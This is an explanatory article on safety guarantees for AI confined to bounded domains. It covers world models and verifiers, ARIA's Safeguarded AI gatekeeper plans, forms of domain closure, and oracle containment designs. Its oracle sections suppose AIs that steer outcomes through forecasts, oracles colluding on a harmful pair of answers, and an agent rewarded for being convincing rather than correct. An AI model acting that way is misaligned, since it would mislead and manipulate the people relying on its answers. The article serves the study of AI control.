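# Downstream effects of outputs from AI systems confined to a bounded domain

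## How safety guarantees for AI in a bounded domain work

An AI system that operates entirely inside a bounded domain, such as a laboratory, a factory or an electricity grid, can still change things far away. The domain's boundary separates what a mathematical model of it describes from everything else. Anything that leaves the domain is an output, including goods, designs, findings, data, code, prices and orders. A downstream effect is a change that an output causes in the outside world after it leaves. If a drug from an automated laboratory injures a patient two years later, the injury is a downstream effect, whereas a solvent fire in the laboratory is an accident inside the domain.

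Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and nobody has one for the whole world. Many of these researchers therefore propose starting with domains that people can describe well. But the system's outputs, such as products, findings and prices, still leave the domain, and it is far from clear how useful a guarantee about the domain is to people outside it.

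### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

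Suppose an AI controls a regional electricity grid. Every five minutes it reads demand and generation, then tells power stations and batteries how much to supply. Each transmission line overheats above a certain load, so the controller must keep every line within its limit. The world model would be the equations for how power flows through the network, plus a range of possible demand, weather and equipment failures. The specification might require that, over the next 24 hours, the chance of any line exceeding its limit stays below one in a million. The verifier searches for a proof that the controller achieves this. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it, so the operators don't need to understand the controller or trust whatever AI found the proof.

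In the paper's formal version, the controller is a policy π that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over next actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty can't be given reliable probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. For example, engineers may know how often lightning strikes a power line but have no good probability for what a human operator does in a panic. The verifier then has to check every possibility the model allows. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

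Without a world model, one can verify only what Dalrymple and colleagues call input-output relations, where "output" means the command that the controller issues. For example, an engineer can establish that a small change in a meter reading never produces a large change in the commands by analysing the controller alone. "No line overheats" is an input-outcome relation, because it depends on what the network does with the command. The same instruction to raise generation by 50 megawatts may be harmless on Monday and overload a line on Tuesday, when a parallel line is down for repairs. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), likewise argues that input-output properties can capture robustness to adversarial inputs, but no physical kind of safety.

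The guarantee is therefore conditional. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification offers a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. Most of the assumptions are in the world model, whose quality can vary from part to part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from no model at all, through learned black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have audited, to formally verified abstractions of physical law. They expect a single system to mix these levels, with rigorous models of its engineering and weaker models of its interactions with society. This is awkward for AI in a bounded domain, because its outputs go into society, where the models are weaker.

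### How far out the model must reach

The definition also sets three criteria. The safety specification should encode what society considers acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should give its guarantee with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification", and where feasible it should err towards overestimating them.

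Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be a "complete" model of the world, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Without this qualification, a model of a grid controller's future effects would have to cover a great deal, including a hospital that loses power and a smelter that closes because electricity became too expensive.

The two statements are consistent, but they leave open how much the model must include, which depends on what counts as "relevant". If the specification covers only line loads, a model of the network satisfies the third criterion, and the smelter is irrelevant by definition. If the specification forbids the controller to cause anyone's death, the model must also include the effects of the electricity supply on homes and hospitals. Whoever writes the specification therefore also decides what the model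 may leave out, and an engineer who can model only the network has an incentive to write a specification that covers only the network.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee safety, because a model can predict well and still omit variables that safety depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, distinguishes a model that suffices for a task from one that suffices for safety. Two situations can be identical for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. The survey mostly covers robots and vehicles, but the distinction also applies to AI systems confined to a bounded domain. A power grid model could forecast every line load perfectly and contain no variable for whether a patient's home ventilator has power.

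### ARIA's harm formula

Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA contains the best-known attempt to write "the AI harms nobody" as a specification:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one complete outcome of everything unknown, such as the weather, equipment failures and demand. Ω is the space of all such outcomes, with probabilities attached. S is the controller's slot in the world model. WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is the course of events that the model predicts when the AI fills that slot and the unknowns turn out as ω. WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω), the do-nothing baseline, is the course of events it predicts for the same ω when the AI does nothing.

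∃v:V means "there is someone, v, among the people V". Harmed(v) is true of a course of events in which v comes to harm, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The large bracket is true when at least one person comes to harm with the AI and would have escaped it without the AI. E averages over all ω, counting true as 1 and false as 0, which gives the probability that there is such a person. This probability must stay below 10⁻⁴, so a million simulated runs of the grid would on average include fewer than a hundred with such a person.

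Because both histories run on the same ω, the formula doesn't count a lineman's injury against the controller if a storm would have caused it anyway. The formula also doesn't offset harms with benefits, so a controller that prevents ten deaths but causes the death of a different person has still produced a case that counts against it. A case with one victim counts as much as a case with a thousand. Dalrymple offers the formula as an example of what a specification could look like, and a real one would presumably weigh severity.

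For downstream effects, the important part of the formula is WorldModel, because the guarantee covers only people the model includes. Nothing in the formula restricts V to people inside the domain. But if the model ends at the substation, the patient on the ventilator appears in neither history, so Harmed is never true of that patient and the controller can pass whatever happens in the patient's home.

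The thesis contains support for both a wide and a narrow scope. It aims for models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm", and it calls for models of different domains to connect, so that a model of vaccine research could feed into a model of an epidemic. The effect of laboratory research on an epidemic is a clear example of a downstream effect. A later revision, also published as Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asks for "domain-specific, finite-horizon" guarantees and a particular focus on harm caused "from within the system itself". This wording limits where the harm starts, but it is unclear whether it also limits where the harm ends up. People disagree about whether a specification should cover harm outside the system at all.

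Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a somewhat different definition of harm, which compares the outcome with a "default utility", roughly what one would normally expect, instead of with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. They write that making this definition cover the downstream implications of an event in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Why proponents favour bounded domains

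Safety guarantees are more feasible in a bounded domain, most obviously because people can build a model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already write adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers. They doubt that this will work for AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Dalrymple based the selection criteria for ARIA's first applications on this idea. A suitable area is "known in principle", meaning that the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts and not from missing science or measurements. It is also "predictable in principle", meaning that tiny differences in the starting conditions do not make the forecast useless. Balancing an electricity grid was one of the leading candidates.

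Safety requirements are also easier to specify in a bounded domain. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions or that a controlled system must stay within a safe region. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a model of nearly everything the advice might affect.

A bounded domain also makes it easier to limit how long a safety guarantee must hold. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that holds for n steps in the model supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in reality. For a grid controller acting every five minutes, with ε at one in a million, this confidence is about 99.97% over a day and about 90% over a year. Even over one day, the model could be wrong with a probability of nearly 3 in 10,000, which is more than ARIA's example formula would allow for harm.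 So it makes sense to certify a controller for a short period, check continuously whether reality still matches the model, and hand over to a simple backup controller when it doesn't. An operator can do this in a control room, but it is much harder to do for a molecule that has been on sale for a year.

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal, makes the domain's boundary part of the safety requirement. It separates a system's effects inside the domain from those outside, and assesses how tightly people can bound each kind and how reliably they can interrupt it. A system qualifies only if these four assessments together justify the belief that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds on outside effects should be stronger, because people usually have less control there, and it should be effectively impossible for effects inside the domain to "diffuse" out. The proposal rules out poorly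 understood domains where large harm is possible, and gives automated research on AI safety as an example.

Its example of a system that already qualifies is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a reasonable choice if the worry is an AI catastrophe, but it fits the ban on diffusion rather badly, since AlphaFold is useful because biologists use its predictions outside the domain. The proposal must mean something narrower than "no effects outside", and a "closed" domain can mean several things.

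### ARIA's change of course

ARIA intended the certified controller to be the showpiece of its programme. Dalrymple's first thesis described a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it operate only within agreed specifications. In November 2025 the agency dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for this. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The agency then cancelled a planned call for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI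 can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure.

Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI* describes the shift more fully. Under it, £18 million moves from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The hoped-for uses still include grids, supply chains and clinical trials, and an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing is still an example of a specification. However, cybersecurity now comes first, which changes what the guarantee applies to. A verified encryption library is itself an output and does no good until other people run it, whereas a grid controller stays where its operators installed it.

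A regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case needs good reason to think that the proof applies to the system in question. Ammann therefore wants verified artefacts to "travel across organisational boundaries with their assurance claims intact". That would be real progress for those who receive them, but a proof still covers only what its specification mentions. Ammann treats effects outside the specification as a question for institutions, and asks how they can ensure that the downsides of AI-enabled research are "actively mitigated rather than left as externalities".

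### A laboratory, a chip factory and a grid

An automated drug laboratory and a chip factory are bounded domains that raise the same problem as the grid controller in different forms. In the laboratory, an AI chooses compounds, robots make and test them, and the results guide the next choice. In the factory, an AI adjusts the machines that etch circuits onto silicon and schedules the work between them. The laboratory sends out candidate drugs, findings and data. The factory sends out chips, product designs and orders for materials. The grid controller sends out electricity, prices and instructions to generators.

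For the laboratory, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that bounds how much disease or damage the identified molecules could cause. The verifier applies this test while the molecule is still in the laboratory, even though the test concerns effects outside it. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

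## Three things a closed domain can mean

The owner of a laboratory might call it closed because no unexpected disturbance gets in, because everything that leaves goes through one guarded door, or because nothing that happens there affects anything outside. A laboratory can have one of these properties without the others.

Let a be what the AI chooses to do, b be everything that crosses the boundary outward, and w be the state of the outside world. Each can cover a period of time. For a grid controller, a might be a month of decisions, and b might be the electricity, prices and instructions that left the control room during that month.

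- Input closure: w disturbs the domain only in ways that the domain's model allows for.
- Channel closure: for a given b, w no longer depends on a.
- Output closure: w has the same probability distribution for every a that the AI may choose.

The three labels are this reference's own. "Depends" means causal dependence, not correlation. A grid controller will act differently when it sees a storm coming, and the same storm will tear off roofs, but the controller's choice doesn't damage the roofs.

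In the drug laboratory, input closure fails if a power cut ruins an experiment and the model doesn't include power cuts. Channel closure fails if the AI's work can reach people by a route missing from the list of outputs, such as a technician's conversation at home. Output closure fails once a doctor prescribes a drug that would not otherwise have existed.

### What other fields count as closed

The most familiar classification comes from thermodynamics. *Systems, Surroundings, and the Universe*, a University of Texas teaching page, distinguishes open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, from closed systems, which exchange only energy, and isolated systems, which exchange neither. A chip factory is open in this sense. But the classification depends only on whether matter or energy crosses the boundary, in either direction, and a laboratory that let out no matter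 could still email someone the formula for a poison.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) suggests defining it as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". He takes for granted that a rabbit's egg cell has plenty of energy to grow, and asks why it grows into a rabbit and not a dog. Since a system can be open to one thing and closed to another, calling a domain "closed" is informative only if we say what it is closed to. For downstream effects, what matters is influence, meaning whether a different choice by the AI would change anything outside the domain.

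Computer scientists who verify designs have a definition close to input closure. *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) defines a closed system as one whose behaviour depends entirely on its own state, and an open system as one whose behaviour also depends on how it interacts with its environment. This definition concerns only what enters the system, so a closed system can still affect things outside it. A church clock is more or less closed in this sense, but if it runs slow, people who rely on it may miss their train.

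Input closure is a weaker condition, since storms and power cuts may affect the domain as long as the model includes them. Kupferman and colleagues argue that one should check an open system against arbitrary environments. For the kinds of requirement that engineers commonly write, such as "no line ever overheats", existing tools work as they are or with easy adjustments. Checking more complicated requirements, which concern the futures that remain possible at each point, is much harder, and the computation can grow exponentially.

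People can also achieve input closure by sealing windows, testing deliveries and installing backup power, but they must then make sure the AI doesn't undo it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that when a proof relies on the laws of physics, the specification must also require the system to stay within conditions where those laws are known to be accurate.

### Output closure and noninterference

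Output closure has a close relative in computer security. Suppose that a ministry's intelligence staff and its press office share a computer. The intelligence staff are "noninterfering" with the press office if nothing they do on the machine affects what the press office can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this idea into an exact test. Take any sequence of commands α from all the users, delete every command that came from the intelligence staff, and run the machine again from the start. The press office must see the same result both times:

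out(α) = out(purge(α)) for every α

Here purge(α) is the sequence after the deletions, and out is what the press office sees at the end. If the AI replaces the intelligence staff and everyone outside the domain replaces the press office, this is nearly output closure. Deleting the AI's commands resembles the do-nothing baseline in ARIA's harm formula. Goguen and Meseguer also define isolation, in which influence flows neither into a group nor out of it, just as matter and energy neither enter nor leave an isolated system in thermodynamics.

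The original test is for a machine without randomness. Output closure has to use probabilities, because every working computer changes the physical world in some way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter on election day. Partly because of the apricots, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. They don't want to count this as a large impact, since many small things could have tipped such a close election. If nobody could have predicted which way breakfast would tip it, each candidate's chance of winning, judged beforehand, is the same with apricots as with biscuits, and output closure still holds.

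### Why a useful system can't be output-closed

Noninterference is too strict even for fairly ordinary software. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) gives the example of a secret salary database from which a statistician needs the average. The average depends on the secret salaries, so a program that publishes it violates noninterference. A login screen does too, because anyone who types a wrong password learns that it is wrong.

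For an AI system the conflict is more basic, as a short argument shows.

1. Choose any measure V(w) of how well things go for people outside the domain, such as lives saved or money earned.
2. The expected benefit of a choice a is the average of V(w) over the outside states that may follow a, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Under output closure, those probabilities are the same for every permitted a.
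4. The average of V(w) is therefore also the same for every permitted a, whichever measure V one chose.

The AI's best choice is then no better for anyone outside than its worst. If switching the AI off is among the permitted choices, people outside gain nothing from leaving it on. An output-closed drug laboratory could discover a cure for malaria without making anyone with malaria more likely to recover.

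The argument allows for benefits inside the domain. An AI that ran the air supply of a sealed habitat could be very useful to the people living there. But the laboratory's patients and shareholders are outside the domain, and so are its scientists once they go home. The argument also allows for benefits that don't depend on what the AI does. A dummy burglar alarm deters thieves just by being visible, and a laboratory might attract investors just by announcing that it has an AI. The laboratory would hardly need a capable AI for that, and perhaps could do it without one.

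Relaxing output closure slightly doesn't help much. Suppose that the AI's choice may change the probability of any outside event by at most δ, and that V runs from 0 to 1. The expected benefits of two choices then differ by at most δ. With δ at 10⁻⁴, the threshold in ARIA's example formula, the laboratory could raise a given patient's chance of survival by at most one in ten thousand. Output closure restricts how much the AI's choice can change outside events, whether for better or worse. ARIA's formula limits only harm, so a controller can satisfy it and still do a great deal of good.

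Research on low-impact AI has run into the same difficulty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves something while otherwise changing the world as little as possible, and they call formalising this "elusive". Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much difference the AI makes to the world, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. To calculate one version of R, the AI estimates the probabilities of a great many unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares a world where it is on with a world where it is off. They want millions or even billions of such variables, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

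They acknowledge that low impact seems to rule out any significant action. They propose building "targeted loopholes" for the effects people want, arguing that people often have a much clearer idea of the good they are after than of everything that might go wrong. This seems right for a cancer drug, where the goal is easy to state. But if the designers exempt the drug's effects from R, R no longer protects patients from the drug's bad effects either.

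### What channel closure achieves

Channel closure also permits some effects and blocks the rest, but it sorts them by the route they take. The AI may affect the outside world only through the outputs on a list.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) illustrates this with a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Unencrypted messages arrive on its "Red" side. The text of each message goes through an encryption unit, the Crypto, while the address takes a separate path, the Bypass, because the network's switches have to read it. The "Black" side recombines the two and transmits them. The security policy allows information to pass from Red to Black only through the Crypto or the Bypass.

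Ordinary noninterference can't express this policy, because deleting everything Red did changes Black's messages, as it should in a working device. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a definition for such channels in 1982, but Rushby reports that it was incorrect and that they recognised this themselves. The first satisfactory version, by Haigh and Young, considers everything that happens after Red acts. Red's action may affect Black only if the Crypto or the Bypass acts in between. A similar rule for the drug laboratory could let a decision by the AI affect a hospital only if the dispatch office has released something in between.

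In a footnote, Rushby adds that specifying what the Crypto and the Bypass must do is "a separate problem". It is a large one, since a Crypto that passed on every message unencrypted would still satisfy the policy.

The same division of labour applies to an AI in a bounded domain. Let B be a set of outputs such that, if the domain sends out anything in B, the probability that it causes serious harm outside is at most η. Suppose that the verifier proves that the AI sends out something not in B with probability at most δ. If channel closure holds, then

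probability of causing serious harm outside ≤ δ + η

because the harm must come either from an output that isn't in B or from one that is. With δ at one in a million and η at one in ten thousand, the total is at most 1.01 in ten thousand.

This is progress because it narrows a question about the whole outside world to one about which values of b are acceptable. A good model of the laboratory can supply δ but not η, which depends on what a compound does in human bodies, how doctors prescribe it and what else people might use it for. To supply η, someone still has to know what b does once it is outside.

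The sum also depends on a complete list of channels. A laboratory sends out compounds and data, but also waste water, heat, orders for chemicals and whatever its staff remember when they leave. Even an AI that only answers questions has a channel to the outside through the people who read its answers. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model captures everything the machine gives its users, and they set aside whatever users learn by other means. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which containment methods, if any, an AI developer uses, so their framework doesn't by itself establish channel closure. The developer would have to prove it within the world model or list it as an assumption.

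### Rules for what may leave

In computer security, the theory of declassification covers how to write such lists. Declassification means deliberately releasing information that a system otherwise keeps secret. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification rules by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A drug laboratory could use all four kinds of rules by sending out only certain kinds of compounds, having a safety officer control releases, using a single dispatch office, and waiting for a toxicity test.

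The "what" rules can be quite exact. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then any two odd numbers must produce identical visible results, and so must any two even numbers. The results may differ for 7 and 12, but they must be identical for 7 and 9. Similarly, if a laboratory may publish only whether each compound passed its test, the announcements for two compounds that passed must be identical and give no hint of how either was made.

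A rule of one kind can fail without a rule of another kind. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may record up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the rule doesn't control who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, a laboratory's reports could each be harmless alone but together amount to a recipe. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out the related problem of people inferring forbidden information from permitted information.

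Most of this theory is about protecting secrets, whereas a bad drug is dangerous because it is poisonous. Security researchers also study integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from influencing things that people trust. For integrity, the counterpart of declassification is endorsement, which means deciding to trust something, for example after checking a digital signature. A hospital that accepts a new compound after an independent test is endorsing it in much the same sense. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that untrusted data shouldn't influence the decision to endorse. On that principle, the AI's own toxicity report on its compound shouldn't settle whether the compound is safe.

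They also consider adding "why" to the four kinds of rule, but decide against it. They argue that the reasons for a release matter, but differ between applications and belong to an earlier stage of design. So the theory can help a company ensure that it reveals only the average salary, but the company has to use other means to judge whether publishing the average will start a strike.

### A greenhouse and a grid

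A sealed greenhouse that sells its crop is about as close to a closed domain as a useful business can get. Suppose an AI controls the light, water and air for a crop of lettuce. The growers test the seed and fertiliser, filter the air and recycle the water, so input closure is realistic. The only outputs are lettuce, a little waste, and the greenhouse's demand for electricity. If two lighting schedules draw the same power and yield identical lettuces and waste, the AI's choice between them affects nobody outside, as channel closure requires.

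The greenhouse is not output-closed, because people outside it eat the lettuce. One lighting schedule might save power but leave more nitrate in the leaves, and a model of the greenhouse need not include nitrate's effects on children. Composting the whole crop inside would make the greenhouse nearly output-closed, but it would then supply no food.

| Domain | Input closure | Channel closure | Output closure |
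|---|---|---|---|
| Drug laboratory | Yes, if the model covers power cuts and impure chemicals | Only if the list includes waste and what staff learn | No: patients take the drugs |
| Chip factory | Yes, if the model covers faulty materials and late deliveries | Only if the list includes designs, orders and waste gases | No: the chips run other people's machines |
| Greenhouse that sells its crop | Yes, with tested supplies | Yes, with a short list | No: people eat the crop |
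| Greenhouse that composts its crop | Yes, with tested supplies | Yes, with a shorter list | Nearly, but it feeds nobody |
| Grid with customers who react to prices | No, unless the model covers their reactions | Possibly, if the list includes prices | No: homes and businesses use the power |

The grid is a harder case because the AI's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the AI raises the evening price and thousands of car chargers switch off to wait for a cheaper hour. When the price falls at eleven, they all start at once, and demand jumps beyond the range in the model. The disturbance came from outside, but the AI's own price caused it. Whether a domain is input-closed can therefore depend on what the AI is allowed to do as well as on walls and filters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar possibility with self-driving cars. If human drivers get used to these cars and become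 more aggressive around them, a failure rate that engineers measured earlier may no longer hold.

The operators could limit how fast the price may change, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat. They could widen the range of demand in the model until it covers every plausible reaction, but the verifier might then be unable to prove that any controller is safe. Or they could add the customers to the model, which would then have to describe human behaviour, one of the things a bounded domain was supposed to leave out.

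## Why an AI that can only answer questions still affects the world

People's reactions to an AI's answers make its effects hard to model, just as customers' reactions to prices complicate any model of a grid. In AI safety, an AI that only answers questions is called an "oracle". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling one in *Thinking inside the box*, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) noted that even a perfectly confined oracle can still affect the world through its answers.

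A perfectly confined oracle has channel closure, and its answers are its only output. It lacks output closure, as does any system that is useful to people outside. If a hospital asks which of two antibiotics to stock and follows the advice, the answer affects which patients recover.

A medical textbook also affects the world through its readers. An oracle raises a further worry because its training might give it a reason to choose answers for their effects. Suppose an oracle forecasts a company's profit and earns more reward the closer it comes to the actual figure. If investors read the forecast, the oracle can score well either by predicting the profit or by influencing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones. They propose two designs.

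### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The first is the "counterfactual oracle". Each time it answers a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. The rest of the time, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before people see the answer. The reward is

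R = I_E S(F, o)

where F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer and E is the erasure. I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward is zero whenever people read the answer. S is a score for accuracy. It must be a "proper scoring rule", which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by answering with the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². If a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4, while 5 and 7 both have −5.

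Since only erased answers count, the oracle does best by giving the average value of F in cases where its answer is erased. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it can't change F, and the oracle gains nothing by choosing an answer for its influence.

The method has practical drawbacks. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure, so a drug laboratory would have to pay for some trials without knowing what the oracle predicted. People also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

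### The profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits run from 25 down to 0 if nobody sees a forecast. When the oracle's forecast is public, investors and customers react to it:

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × published forecast

The oracle, a small neural network that learns only from erasures, comes to forecast a profit of 6 for the company whose undisturbed profit is 6. Publishing this forecast raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

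During training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. More training can't fix this. Each erasure improves the network's estimate of the undisturbed profit, u, but publishing a forecast of u changes the actual profit to 1.3u, so even a perfect estimate of u falls short by 0.3u. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally, the mean squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19.

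A predictor that retrained on actual outcomes would instead forecast 7.8 after a profit of 7.8, and that forecast would produce a profit of 8.88. It would then forecast 8.88, which would produce about 9.53. The forecasts would eventually settle at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

| Published forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | |
| 3 | 6 | 3 too low |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low |
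| 10.5 | 10.5 | None |

The accurate forecast raises the company's profit by 75%, far more than the counterfactual oracle's inaccurate one. The profit stays at 6 only if the forecast is 3, half the true figure. So an operator who wanted the oracle to have no effect on this company would have to publish a false forecast or none at all. Computer scientists call forecasts that change what they forecast "performative predictions".

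### Removing the motive leaves the effect

Under the counterfactual design, the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a causal diagram, in which the oracle's answer still affects the world. For example, publishing a forecast of 6 adds 1.8 to the company's profit.

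An AI system can also affect people's behaviour without any motive to do so. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, as in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. An AI system predicted their choices using a fixed policy that never updated, so it could not have been trying to steer them. When it always predicted two boxes, this still changed people's behaviour and made the prediction significantly more accurate. People who looked only at the accuracy might have thought that the AI was improving. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed fairly stable.

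People sometimes ask for a prediction because they want to change the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to help them prevent the predicted harm. Suppose that a grid has an 80% chance of a blackout this evening, and that its operators prepare in proportion to the forecast, so that publishing a probability p cuts the chance to 0.8 × (1 − p). If a counterfactual oracle forecasts 80%, the operators' preparations cut the chance to 16%. A forecaster who has to be right after publication must say about 44%, the only figure that matches the risk after the operators respond. The 80% forecast is less accurate after publication, but it is clearly better because it leaves a much lower risk of a blackout. The operators could avoid the problem by asking how likely a blackout is if they take no precautions, which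 is roughly the question the counterfactual oracle answers anyway.

### Short lists of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", must choose from a list L of answers that people have already judged safe. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, for example, the reward could be

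R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the eventual rank of the one the oracle named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 26 companies, fifth place earns 0.84.

Self-fulfilling answers are possible again, because investors may buy whichever shares the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. The operators can't tell which kind of question they have unless they already know something about how people outside will react.

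The short list limits effects directly, unlike the counterfactual design, because an answer that isn't on the list can't do anything. But the people who drew up the list judged each answer separately, and answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a team that trusts any 5-bit message, of which there are 32, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The team could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but its safety check covered only the 32 messages, not the 1,024 pairs. If neither oracle can earn its reward until both have answered, they may also have an incentive to produce a dangerous pair. So the team should verify and reward the first answer before it asks for the second.

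This remedy removes the incentive to collude, but two answers can still be harmful together by accident. A patient might ask one question about treating high blood pressure and another about eating less salt. The AI might answer the first with an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, and the second with a potassium-based salt substitute. Each is sensible for many people, but together they can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. Verifying each answer separately would miss this. Someone would have to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, and ten 5-bit answers already have more than a million billion possible combinations.

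### An agent whose reward is final before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses timing to remove an AI's motive to seek power over the outside world. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Its text can still affect the outside world once the operator leaves, but by then that reward is final, so outside power would be useless to it.

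BoMAI's world model has to reflect this, but BoMAI learns that model from experience, so Cohen and colleagues penalise models for the memory they use during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the reward depends on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than a true model of the room. From this, they prove that a severe enough penalty can make the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models as close to 1 as desired. The proof concerns the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

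Even if the system works as intended, the operator leaves the room with an answer. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research. They also acknowledge that it has an incentive to be convincing, and that an answer's correctness affects its reward only as far as the operator can recognise it. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a fault can return better informed and ask for the best argument against the next proposal.

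That is reasonable when people can easily test a proposal before they use it. It is less reassuring if the fault is a side effect that takes ten years to appear. Two treatments that impress the operator equally earn the same reward, even if one of them will injure thousands of people. The reward gives the system no incentive to harm the outside world or to avoid harming it. The designers can't solve this by making the reward depend on patients' later health, because the sealed room was meant to keep outside events from affecting the reward.

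### Choosing between self-fulfilling answers

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a more recent proposal for an AI that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the proposal, recognised that several predictions might each come true if the AI made it. Even a purely predictive AI could then, in effect, choose which one comes true.

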